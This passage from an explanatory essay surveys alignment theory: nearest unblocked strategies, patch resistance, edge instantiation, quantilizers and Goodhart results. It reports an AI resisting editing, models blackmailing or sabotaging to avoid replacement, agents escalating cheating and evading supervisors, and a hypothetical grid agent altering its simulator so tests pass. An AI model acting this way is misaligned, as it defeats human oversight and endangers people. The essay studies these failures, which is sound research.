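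| Alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of natural opiates | Yes | None, because the AI can now resist editing |

Between the last two plans, the AI goes back to helping landladies, and all seems well. One of the patches, a penalty on anyone who gives drugs without consent, would also give the AI a reason to shut down psychiatric hospitals, so the programmers have to make an exception for at least the nicer parts of those hospitals.

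In Yudkowsky's notation, *U_i* is the AI's utility function in round *i*, and *X_i* is the best option it can reach, which the programmers dislike. They add a penalty term *P_i* to produce a new function *U_(i+1)*, and the AI settles on an option *X_i\** that looks acceptable. When the strategy space then widens, the best option under *U_(i+1)* becomes *X_(i+1)*, which resembles *X_i* but differs just enough to escape *P_i*, so the programmers need another penalty, *P_(i+1)*.

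Suppose that telling jokes scores 10 points and administering heroin scores 90. The 100-point penalty lowers heroin's score to −10, so the AI tells jokes and the patch seems to have worked. Once the AI learns about cocaine, which scores 85 and carries no penalty, it switches to administering cocaine. Heroin scored well because of its effect on the brain. The penalty didn't lower the value of that effect, so any other option that produces it keeps its high score.

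The notation requires a gain in capability, so it fits only some of the rows. Cocaine and the new drug appear after such a gain. The separate system, the paid helpers and the advertisements appear without one, presumably because the AI could already have chosen them and had ranked them lower. A patch could therefore fail at once, or hold for a while and fail when the system improves.

The notation doesn't guarantee that *X_(i+1)* will be close to *X_i*. That depends on similar options having similar scores. If telling jokes were worth 88 points, the AI would have gone on telling jokes after it learned about cocaine. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that the forbidden behavior probably scored well, since the AI was attempting it, and that its neighbors probably do too. A close substitute is therefore likely to exist, but a more distant option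 could still score higher. The argument also leaves open how to measure closeness. Switching to cocaine changes the drug but not who gives it, while using paid helpers changes who gives it but not the drug.

An earlier version of the article said that programmers skilled enough to keep such an AI honest, transparent and editable throughout would hardly be foolish enough to tell it to maximize happiness. The current version drops this remark and says instead that nobody should rely on those safeguards, or try to maximize happiness while excluding bad methods one at a time. The deleted remark was fair, because the example oddly combines very good safety engineering with a very crude goal.

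### When the claim should hold

After Paul Christiano questioned in the comments whether anyone would build such a system, Yudkowsky promised to edit the article and explain where the problem comes from. The current version lists three preconditions.

First, the AI must choose actions for their consequences, or run some other search in which the criterion that led it to *X* can also lead it to a similar *X′*. A program that replays a fixed list of moves does not qualify, because it would not search for a replacement if someone deleted a move.

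The claim also requires a rich domain, so it should fail in tic-tac-toe, where a designer can check every square for a substitute. But if a designer rules out heroin in the real world, some other chemical or trick will very likely have nearly the same effect.

Finally, the AI must lack an exact specification of what its designers value. Yudkowsky contrasts this with chess. The game is too complicated for people to identify winning moves with certainty, but a program can recognize exactly which final positions count as a win, so its designers don't have to keep patching its definition of good play. This holds for chess as a formal game, but a machine that could bribe its opponent or tamper with the cameras would need a specification that covered those actions too.

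Yudkowsky allows that one kind of chess program would still show the pattern. An early program might keep moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its programmers forbid that, it may move the queen to the left edge for the same reason. The definition of winning is exact, but the program's way of choosing moves is faulty, and the ban doesn't fix it. The example suggests a simpler version of the third precondition, which is that a problem will probably recur when a patch removes an option but not the reason the option ranked highly. Hibbard later tried to remove the reason with a formula that scored futures by the values people held before the machine changed them.

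The article's only real-world evidence is about people. Yudkowsky concedes that humans who obey the law are a poor analogy for algorithms, but says that when a government outlaws a profitable practice, the result is "very often" a similar practice that barely complies with the letter of the law. He gives no cases or counts. A commenter on Armstrong's post offered a machine example, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which found nearby strategies several times after rule changes in a naval wargame. In 2026 Rogero wrote that AI agents often escalate when developers block one way of cheating. People noticed all of these cases because a substitute appeared, so we can't tell from them how often a patch works.

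### The argument from complex values

The preconditions explain how a substitute can arise after one patch. Yudkowsky argues that the problem will return even after many patches because human values are complex. His example is "poisonous", which is a single word, but no short description in terms of molecular structure separates poisonous substances from safe ones. The category has high algorithmic complexity, meaning that even the shortest program for sorting its members from everything else would be long.

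"Low-value" is supposed to be a word of the same kind. Yudkowsky says the instruction "make us happy, but not in weird, low-value ways" would be enough for an AI that already represented everything people value. For any other AI, the programmers have to convey a great deal of information, even though the instruction seems simple to people and an AI that keeps finding new weird ways seems perverse. He concludes that neither a few patches nor a set of labeled examples is likely to cover every relevant dimension, so the problem will come back whenever the strategy space widens.

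The conclusion about hand-written patches is plausible, since a short list of prohibitions can't spell out a long description. The conclusion about examples needs further argument, because a complex category, such as cats in photographs, can be learned from examples if the learner's built-in tendencies or earlier training supply what the examples leave out.

Arbital's *Correlated coverage* contains the missing premise, which is that values consist of many separate parts, and getting one right doesn't make the others right. Suppose an AI decides 1,000 issues as people would want, and these issues involve 12 of the terms in human values. Its answers determine those 12 terms. If issue 1,001 depends on a thirteenth term that never mattered before, nothing in the AI's record determines what it will do.

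Other subjects have a core that connects their parts. Human brains evolved to work out things such as which plants were poisonous and which rivals were plotting, and they later worked out general relativity. The article attributes this to a common method of updating beliefs on evidence and preferring simple explanations. A system with this method can handle new factual questions without a separate patch for each.

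A long series of failed patches may not show whether a subject is complex or has a simple structure that nobody has found yet. The Arbital entry *patch resistant*, which contains the shutdown example, describes a case from early AI research. A ringing burglar alarm suggests a burglar, but much less so if there has just been an earthquake. Researchers who represented everything in formal logic tried to capture this with "nonmonotonic" logics, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion, and they ran into one special case after another. Bayesian networks, which represent causes and their probabilities, handle the example compactly. The entry uses this history to show how frustrating patching can be, but the special cases came from the logic, and the subject turned out to have a simple structure. An earlier draft of the entry left more room for the possibility that the same is true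 of values. It defined patch resistance relative to the current state of the art, so someone could call a problem patch-resistant and still believe that a goal system with full coverage was possible and would remove most of the problem.

### Learning a rule from several patches

Armstrong's proposal to have a robot infer "don't break vases" from a list of forbidden colors depends on the robot's ability to generalize from examples. He points out that even the first patch requires some learning, because "don't break white vases" has to apply at all times, in all places and in all kinds of lighting, and no designer could write out each case.

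He then sets a much harder problem. The robot has been patched not to break vases, vacuum the cat, use bleach on paintings, or obey orders from a drunk human. Armstrong would like it to infer "don't imprison small children" from patches like these. He asks whether any set of examples could be rich enough for a machine to work out most of the other restrictions people want, and whether it could do so without simply learning to manipulate the human. He leaves both questions open.

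One commenter was optimistic because neural networks tend to learn fairly simple functions before complicated ones. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a rule with an exception for every color nobody has mentioned, so the loophole would be harder for a network to learn. Another replied that this helps only when the rule people want is the simpler one. If people deliver rewards by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" may be the simplest theory that fits the data, and a machine that learned it would have a reason to seize the button.

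The happiness example has the same ambiguity. A learner might infer a rule against drugs from penalties on heroin, cocaine and marijuana. That rule would exclude the new drug, which a literal list would miss, but not the altered brains at the end of the example. To exclude those, the learner would need to infer something about why people object to the drugs.

### What language models do with examples

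Language models train on an enormous amount of human writing before they see such examples. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this weakens the argument from the complexity of values. OpenAI's GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, at least in text, and usually did what users intended. In Barnett's view, the complexity of values is a reason for designers to have an AI learn them instead of writing them out by hand, but it is little evidence about whether learning them is hard.

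Barnett summarizes Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger as answering that an AI can understand human values without caring about them, and that getting it to care was always the hard part. Barnett agrees that GPT-4's answers don't show that it cares, but argues that designers can ask such a model to judge an outcome and use its answer as a measure of value. In a passage Barnett quotes, Soares grants that one possible reason for pessimism, that humanity would be completely foreign to the AI, doesn't apply to language models.

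Barnett's point counts against the claim that no manageable instruction can convey "low-value". It doesn't show that a model will apply its knowledge when it generalizes from a correction, and two experiments from 2026 bear on that. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small language model on documents about how it should behave. The first copy's documents explained certain cheese preferences by a concern for affordability, and the second's explained them by pro-American values. The researchers then trained both copies on identical examples of those preferences. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. As Yudkowsky had argued, the examples alone did not determine what the models learned. The earlier training did, and the researchers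 controlled it.

Li and colleagues also compared two ways of strengthening a set of five rules. One version added many subrules, and another of the same length explained the reasons behind the rules. In the test scenarios, a model working as a company's email agent had a chance to do harm to avoid being replaced. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify the harm. For one model this happened in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the reasons. For a second model the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Patching the rules with subrules therefore helped, but explaining the reasons at the same length left fewer loopholes.

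*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to patching a known failure. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22% of runs on tests that gave it chances to blackmail people, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined very similar temptations, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. Training on responses that also reasoned about the ethics of the situation lowered it to about 3%.

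They got their best results from examples that looked much less like the tests. In these examples, a user faced a dilemma and the model gave careful advice. Training on three million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations worked as well on the tests as training on about 85 million tokens of the imitation temptations, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on imitation temptations, almost never used blackmail in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

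These results show that a learner can generalize even when the category is complex. They also show that the failure Yudkowsky expected can occur when developers correct a model with near copies of the bad case, the obvious response to finding one. Neither experiment tests the thirteenth term, because even a test that differs greatly from the training examples covers only situations that researchers have thought to construct.

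### Models with several goals

Yudkowsky's AI has one goal, to which programmers attach penalties. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) restated the problem for models that acquire their goals in training. In the paper's sense, a model has a goal if it consistently chooses its behavior by predicting whether that behavior will lead to outcomes it favors. Training might give one model several goals, some that people want and some that they don't, and with luck the wanted goals would keep the model from acting on the others.

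Their example is a model that has learned to be honest and to make as much money as possible. Its learned idea of honesty differs slightly from the human one. If it can devise a wide range of new ways to make money, some of them will probably be honest by the model's standard but dishonest by people's. The more situations the model can handle, the riskier it becomes to assume that the two standards match.

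In this version the model learns the constraint, so nobody has to write a penalty term or a list of forbidden acts. The learned constraint may be a good approximation of what people meant, which makes the argument harder to dismiss as a criticism of crude designs. The argument still requires a model that strongly pursues the unwanted goal. Ngo and colleagues call it an open question how far existing models plan toward goals of this kind, though they expect such planning to become much more extensive.

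The restatement also omits the idea that the new strategy is close to a blocked one. A money-making scheme that the model's idea of honesty fails to rule out is a loophole, but it need not resemble any scheme that people blocked earlier, and there may not have been one. The same paper comes closer to the original claim in its discussion of training. If supervisors penalize misbehavior whenever they catch it, the model may learn which forms go unnoticed. The substitute would then be a subtler version of the old behavior, just beyond what the supervisors can detect, and that limit may differ from the limit of what they meant to forbid.

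Ngo and colleagues cite *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) in support of the warning that small loopholes may lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes. The paper presents a mathematical model in which resources are limited and a machine's reward covers only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state the exact conditions under which endlessly optimizing any such incomplete reward drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. This result concerns how bad an outcome can get, not whether it resembles an earlier one. They also show that letting the person update the reward over time can lead to better outcomes. Patching is one way to update a reward, so their model doesn't support the view that repeated repair is hopeless.

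### Listing what is allowed

The Arbital article advises restricting an AI to a set of approved strategies. A strategy that nobody has considered is then excluded until someone approves it. If the AI could instead use any strategy not on a list of prohibitions, unconsidered strategies would be permitted, and every widening of the strategy space would bring new risks.

Nobody can list every acceptable action either, so the AI has to generalize narrowly from approved examples. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates this with a category that includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 or 28. "All odd numbers" fits, but it also admits −1 and 9^999. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is narrower, and "prime numbers between 3 and 19" is narrower still. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" admits nothing new, so it is useless for a machine that has to do anything it hasn't already seen. The aim is a rule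 that is fairly simple and admits as little as possible.

The same article applies the idea to making a safe burrito. A machine that learns the simplest boundary between burritos and other things has no reason to exclude poison unless it has seen a poisoned burrito labeled as a negative example. As with the drugs in the happiness example, if its trainers show it a burrito containing botulinum toxin, it may still accept ricin, and if they add ricin, it may accept radioactive iodine. A conservative learner would stay close to the good burritos it had seen, none of which were poisonous, so its trainers wouldn't need to think of every poison. It would also prefer familiar methods, such as buying ingredients and cooking them, and could refer any unusual step to a person for approval.

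A narrow rule also excludes good options that happen to be new, and a familiar option can still be bad. In the article's example, a conservative machine that is supposed to produce smiles would avoid inventing new drugs but might still administer an existing one, such as heroin. A powerful optimizer could also search all the options that count as conservative for the one that scores highest. According to the article, the idea of conservatism might be simple enough to have no loopholes, but a simple and conservative category could still contain some dangerous instances.

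## From 2015: the claim that hard optimization favors extreme cases

Even a narrow category of approved options has many members, and an optimizer will choose the one that scores highest. In the Arbital article on edge instantiation, Yudkowsky and others expect that choice to be a weird extreme for most utility functions that people might write down or teach. They treat this problem as a special case of Bostrom's perverse instantiation. They count the hypothesis as true only if the problem matters in practice for advanced AI and comes back after most simple attempts to fix it.

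### Why the extreme is not a random misreading

An instruction to produce smiles is ambiguous, because many objects could count as a smile. Ambiguity alone would cause only occasional failures. Suppose a million objects count, and a thousand of them are so odd that nobody would accept them. A machine that picked at random would choose an odd one about once in a thousand tries. A machine that always picks the top-scoring object would fail every time if that object is odd. Tightening the definition until only ten odd objects remain makes the random machine a hundred times safer, but it doesn't help the ranking machine if one of those ten scores highest.

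The observation Soares quoted, that neglected variables go to extremes, comes from Stuart Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). It gives a reason to expect odd objects to score highest. Russell added that the solution may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables.

A machine with a fixed mass *M* of material can make *N* = *M*/*m* smiling faces of mass *m* each. The objective includes *N* but not *m*. With 1,000 kilograms of material, the machine can make 1,000 faces of a kilogram each or a billion faces of a milligram each. The count keeps rising as *m* shrinks, until *m* reaches the smallest mass at which something still counts as a smile, which is how Yudkowsky arrived at molecular smiley faces.

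A machine maximizing the number of smiles would make each one as small as possible, because smaller smiles leave material for more of them. This reasoning applies only if the machine is maximizing something, since a machine that had to make exactly 1,000 smiles could make them any size it had material for. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* raises this doubt about Russell's claim. The claim is probably true when the machine pushes the listed variables to unusual values, but it might not be when those variables only have to take plausible ones. The doubt is weaker if the machine isn't sure it will hit its target, because it can then keep working to improve its chances.

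Yudkowsky and others name two premises. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which here means that a highly capable optimizer doesn't automatically pursue what people meant by its goal. Loosemore had disputed this. The second is that human values are complex. If they were simple enough to write down in full, the highest-scoring option would be what people wanted, even if it looked strange, because its score would reflect every drawback.

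### Repairs that leave a ranking in place

A pass-or-fail goal is an obvious repair, but the cauldron machine would still build helpers to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. With this goal, though, a small penalty is enough to prevent that. The helpers add just 0.0009 to the expected score, so any larger penalty for building them makes the four buckets the better plan. If the score instead grew with the amount of water, 4,000 buckets would score a thousand times as much as four, and only a very large penalty would hold the machine back. The designer still has to penalize the right thing, which the 50-kilogram limit failed to do.

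Another fix is to have the machine accept any plan whose expected score meets a threshold. Such an agent, often called a satisficer, can still flood the room if some step of its planning ranks the acceptable plans and happens to put the flood first.

Yudkowsky and others add that a satisficer might build a second machine that maximizes, because maximizing is a very good way to reach a threshold and the threshold doesn't rule out delegating the job. An instruction not to try too hard would therefore have to cover every stage of the machine's reasoning and every machine it might build, and they saw no clear way to write one. Their argument shows that a threshold permits the extreme plan, but it doesn't show how often a satisficer would choose it.

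Designers could also make the machine avoid plans with a large impact on the world. Yudkowsky and others knew of no formula that captured what people mean by impact, and the penalty terms that Yudkowsky tried in his Stanford talk show how such formulas go wrong. Avoiding large impacts also wouldn't rule out every extreme case. A machine that has to produce one smiling face could draw a smiley on a scrap of paper, which isn't what anyone wanted but has almost no impact.

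### Quantilizers

A satisficer that chose at random from all the acceptable plans would flood the room only as often as floods occurred among those plans. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a fix based on this idea, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the proposal. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each available action, for example the probability that a person would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* (the top 10% if *q* = 0.1), and draws one at random in proportion to the base probabilities.

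At *q* = 1, the machine imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches 0, the machine behaves more and more like a maximizer that can choose only among actions in the base distribution.

The guarantee follows from one inequality, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states exactly. Let *D(a)* be the probability of action *a* under the base distribution and *Q(a)* its probability under the quantilizer. Then *Q(a)* ≤ *D(a)*/*q*, because keeping the top tenth of the distribution can make an action at most ten times as likely. Now let *c(a)* be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c(a)* and adding up over all actions gives

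expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under the base distribution.

The designers don't have to know what the harms are. Suppose one human action in a million would lead to a disaster that the utility function happens to score very highly. A maximizer that can find the action will take it, whereas a 0.01-quantilizer will take it at most once in 10,000 tries. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the analogy of a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, but selecting as hard as possible might leave only bad apples to choose from.

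But this limits how far the machine can improve on its base distribution. A 0.01-quantilizer performs roughly like the best of a hundred human attempts. If only one human attempt in a billion would find a cure for a disease, the machine needs a *q* of about one billionth to find it reliably, and the guarantee then allows up to a billion times the expected harm of an ordinary human attempt.

Repeated decisions can increase the risk further. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes ten choices, each step of a harmful sequence can become ten times as likely, and the whole sequence ten billion times as likely. This matters when the harm comes from the combination of actions, such as ten harmless-looking purchases that together supply the materials for a bomb. If each action does its own separate harm, the expected total rises at most tenfold. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to step-by-step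 decisions under a similar assumption, that the harms are independent, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the policy.

The guarantee is also only as good as the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted one would come from. Human behavior is a natural candidate for tasks people already perform, but it offers little guidance on tasks nobody has attempted.

Carey notes that the guarantee also requires a limit on how much the proxy can underestimate how good an action is, although the proxy may overestimate it. Suppose half of people's usual actions do 1,000 points of hidden good and half do 1,000 points of hidden harm, so the average is zero and the base distribution looks safe. If the harmful half scores higher on the proxy, a 0.5-quantilizer will always choose from that half. The loss has no upper limit, because 1,000 could be replaced with any larger number. When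 hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee.

Carey tried the method on three simulated tasks in which the proxy differed from true performance, and ordinary optimizers exploited the proxy in all three. A car that scored points for being far to the right sat on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. A hopping robot that scored points for leaning forward fell over. A pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. Quantilizers trained on the top-ranked human play had better true performance than the optimizers in every task. They clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, and only at *q* = 0.01. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the one task that met the conditions of the guarantee. The guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, and Carey's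 programs could only approximate one from samples of human play.

A quantilizer still ranks actions by a utility function, but the designs in *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* don't use one.

### When leaving something out does damage

Russell wrote that neglected variables "often" go to extremes and that the result "may" be undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell replaced these words with conditions. They describe the state of the world by *L* attributes, all of which a person values, and assume the following:

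- The person's true utility *U* is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
- Resources are limited. A continuous function *C* measures how much a state uses, more of any attribute uses more, and only states with *C* ≤ 0 are possible.
- Each attribute *k* has a floor *b_k* below which it cannot fall.
- The machine's proxy is continuous, depends on fewer than *L* attributes, and rises with each of those.
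- The machine eventually pushes the proxy as high as the constraints allow, or upward without limit if they set no maximum.

They first prove that if the process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. Otherwise, the machine could lower a missing attribute slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. Even with the missing attributes at this extreme, the person may still be better off than at the start.

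The main theorem gives the condition under which optimizing an incomplete proxy can bring true utility down to any level *u* or below, however low *u* is, if the floor under some missing attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy and every *u* if and only if, for each *u*, the set of possible states with true utility of at least *u* is compact. Loosely, compactness means that pushing the world far enough in any direction eventually leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

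Diminishing returns are the usual reason for this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as (∂*U*/∂*s_i*)/(∂*C*/∂*s_i*), roughly the true utility that one more unit of resources would add if the machine used it on attribute *i*. The compactness condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls toward zero without ever rising as the attribute grows, *U* and *C* are each sums of separate terms for the attributes, and an extra unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources.

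A small example shows both the damage and its limit. Let the true value be √*a* + √*b* and the proxy be √*a*. Resources total 100, with 20 spent on *a*, 20 on *b* and 60 unspent. Assume the machine uses the unspent 60 before it takes anything from *b*.

| *a* | *b* | Unspent | Proxy √*a* | True value √*a* + √*b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 4.47 | 8.94 |
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 7.07 | 11.54 |
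| 80 | 20 | 0 | 8.94 | 13.42 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 9.49 | 12.65 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 | 9.95 | 10.95 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

While there are spare resources, the proxy and the true value rise together. Once the spare resources run out, each extra unit of *a* takes a unit from *b*. At *a* = 80 and *b* = 20, the extra unit of *a* adds about 0.06 to the true value and the lost unit of *b* removes about 0.11, so the exchange is already a net loss. The loss grows as *b* shrinks, and exchanging the last unit of *b* lowers the true value by almost a full point.

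The final value of 10 is still higher than the initial 8.94. The damage stops because *b* can't fall below zero, so the example doesn't have the low floor that the theorem requires. Suppose instead that *b* could become a debt, with each unit of debt subtracting one point from the true value. With 20 units of debt, *a* would reach 120 and the proxy 10.95, but the true value would be about −9. More debt would raise the proxy and lower the true value without limit.

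How the true value combines *a* and *b* matters as much as the floor, because an extreme allocation is harmless when the things people value can fully replace one another. If the true value were *a* + *b*, moving a unit from *b* to *a* would change nothing, and reducing *b* to zero would leave the person with 100 points, up from 40.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyze two repairs. The first requires the machine to keep every attribute outside the proxy fixed, and in the example it then stops at a true value of 13.42. They concede that this is hard to arrange when those attributes are numerous and partly unknown. In the second, the person keeps changing the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the moment. At *a* = 80 and *b* = 20, the true value is twice as sensitive to *b* as to *a*, so the person would switch the proxy to √*b* and stop the machine at 50 each, where the true value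 peaks at 14.14. The second repair works only if the machine doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond, and doesn't interfere with the person's corrections.

### When errors in the score do damage

A proxy can also go wrong by assigning options the wrong values. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value of an output and *X* is the error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

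Their results depend on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like a bell curve.

The paper is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training language models on people's judgments. To keep a model from exploiting errors in the reward, developers penalize it for moving away from the original model. They measure the distance between the new distribution *P* and the old one *Q* by the KL divergence, the sum of *P(x)* log(*P(x)*/*Q(x)*) over all outputs *x*. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

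The trick is to produce outputs with enormous scores very rarely. Suppose that, under the original model, the probability of a score above *t* is 1/*t*³. A new policy could give such scores a total probability of 10/*t*, which adds at least about 10 to the average reward. The divergence is about 0.15 for *t* = 1,000 and about 0.0003 for *t* = 1,000,000. If the original probability were *e*^(−*t*) instead, the divergence would be about 10 for either value of *t*, and the penalty would work as intended. When only the error is heavy-tailed, the huge scores can come from errors alone, leaving the policy's true value no higher than the original model's.

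Kwa and colleagues obtain similar results without the penalty by keeping only outputs whose proxy score exceeds some threshold and raising the threshold without limit. They suggest that this procedure could also describe a satisficer that picks at random among acceptable actions. They assume that error and true value are independent. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the average true value of the remaining outputs falls back to the average before selection. If the error's tail falls off fast enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit.

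"Catastrophic" is a strong word for the bad case here, because selection fails to improve the output but doesn't drive true value below the starting point. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when over-optimizing the proxy is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy determines which of the two occurs.

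Independence is a strong assumption, and weaker versions don't guarantee the good case. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error has light tails and averages zero at every level of true value, but is large for outputs with a true value between −1 and 1 and zero for all others. The highest scores then come almost entirely from these mediocre outputs, so the average true value never rises above 1, however strict the selection.

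Kwa and colleagues also found that the scores of existing reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. Yet other researchers had seen true performance fall as models optimized such rewards too hard. Kwa and colleagues suspect this is because error and quality are not independent, so outputs with large errors may also tend to be bad. Capping the reward is a simple protection against heavy tails, but it has a drawback where the real stakes are heavy-tailed. A stock-trading program with capped rewards, for example, has no incentive to take account of enormous gains or losses.

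In 2025, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped independence in two cases. In the first, the true value and the error follow a joint bell-curve distribution with mean zero, variances *a* and *b*, and covariance *c*. Among options with a high proxy score *m*, the average true value is then approximately

*m*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

If true values vary more than errors do (*a* > *b*), the average true value always rises with the proxy score *m*. The proxy becomes less informative about differences among the top options, but a higher-scoring option is still better on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign. If errors vary more than true values, the average true value can fall as the proxy score rises. With *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, a proxy score of 10 goes with an average true value of 8. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the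 same score goes with an average true value of −2.5. Light tails alone therefore don't protect against a large error that runs opposite to the true value.

In their second case, the errors are heavy-tailed and the largest ones tend to go with the lowest true values. As the threshold *m* rises, the average true value falls toward zero, the worst possible value, instead of staying at its ordinary average. For large *m*, it is proportional to 1/*m*^(*s*−1), where a larger *s* means a lighter tail. Doubling *m* therefore cuts it to a quarter when *s* = 3 and to an eighth when *s* = 4. A lighter tail makes the result worse, the reverse of what happens when errors are independent of true values.

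These tail results only partly support edge instantiation. They predict how good the top-scoring options will be, but not whether those options will look strange. An output could score highly because of an enormous error and still look ordinary.

### How much a fixed goal would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that fully understands its environment and maximizes a fixed proxy based only on outcomes. They ask how much information about people's real preferences the proxy must contain for the result to be safe.

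They compare two uninformed machines. A robot with random, untrained controls will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a randomly chosen goal will rearrange the world to suit that goal, which is likely to be disastrous. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold *T* set between these two. Let *v* be the average value of pursuing a randomly chosen goal plus half its standard deviation, and let *p* be the highest average chance that a fully informed agent has of bringing about any particular outcome. A safe proxy must then contain at least

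(1/*p*) × KL(*T*, *v*)

bits of information about people's preferences. KL(*T*, *v*) is the divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities *T* and *v*. The factor 1/*p* arises because the agent may find its first safe outcome unreachable, so the proxy has to identify many alternatives.

The size of the bound depends on the values of the variables. With *T* = 0.5, *v* = 0.01 and *p* equal to one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. If *p* is instead one in a trillion, it is about 290 gigabytes. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues estimate that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion that a safe proxy is impractical depends on such estimates as well as on the theorem.

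The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about similar outcomes. Real preferences aren't independent in this way, and learning them from examples would be hopeless if they were. A second version of the theorem groups similar outcomes and lets the agent generalize perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound could remain very large, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work.

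They agree that a designer can usually patch a particular failure after identifying it, but they think there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They imagine an agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and scores well by avoiding outages and passing simulated tests. Because most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. Both changes raise the risk of a huge blackout.

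In the same paper, Marklund and colleagues prove a more hopeful theorem they call Goldilocks' Law. If the agent has to stay close enough to the best uninformed behavior, some proxy with very little information still does better than no proxy. The theorem requires that some of those uninformed behaviors sometimes turn out better than others, and it assumes finite numbers of policies and outcomes. It shows that a suitable amount of optimization exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

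### Harmful and harmless extremes

An extreme solution is harmless if the objective includes everything that matters. A chess program's best move may look bizarre, but it does no harm if it wins the game. An extreme solution is also harmless if people don't care about the variables pushed to their limits, if they have enough of a substitute for what they lose, or if the neglected variable's minimum is high enough. In the square-root example, even the most extreme allocation leaves the person better off than at the start.

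For an extreme result to be harmful, the objective must also omit or misjudge something people value, and sacrificing it must improve the machine's score. The loss must outweigh whatever the machine provides in return, which is most likely when the neglected thing becomes more valuable as it grows scarce and can be greatly reduced. The machine must also be powerful enough to exhaust the easy gains and reach the point where the loss is this large.

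Yudkowsky and others listed three main ways to avoid the harm, each of which removes one of these requirements. Designers could give the AI a goal that covers everything people value, limit its optimization so that no stage of its reasoning pushes to an extreme, or make it avoid large effects on anything people might care about. Yudkowsky and the others considered all three difficult open problems, but allowed that someone might find another solution.

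The square-root example also shows how early tests can mislead developers, as Yudkowsky and others warned. A developer who tested only machines too weak to get past *a* = 80 would see the true value rise with the proxy in every trial.

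## The dispute over what the defeat of weak proposals shows

Theorems like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's have assumptions that a reader can check against a particular system. The argument from failed proposals is looser. Its premise is that critics found a disastrous way to satisfy each proposal they happened to answer, and its conclusion is that a capable optimizer will find one for the next proposal.

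### What a list of failures can show

If 40% of all proposed goals for a safe AI were sound, the chance that ten drawn at random would all fail would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Ten such failures would therefore be good evidence that fewer than 40% are sound. But if a critic reads many proposals and replies to the ten that look weakest, those ten will probably all fail whether 40% of the proposals are sound or none are, so their failure is almost no evidence either way.

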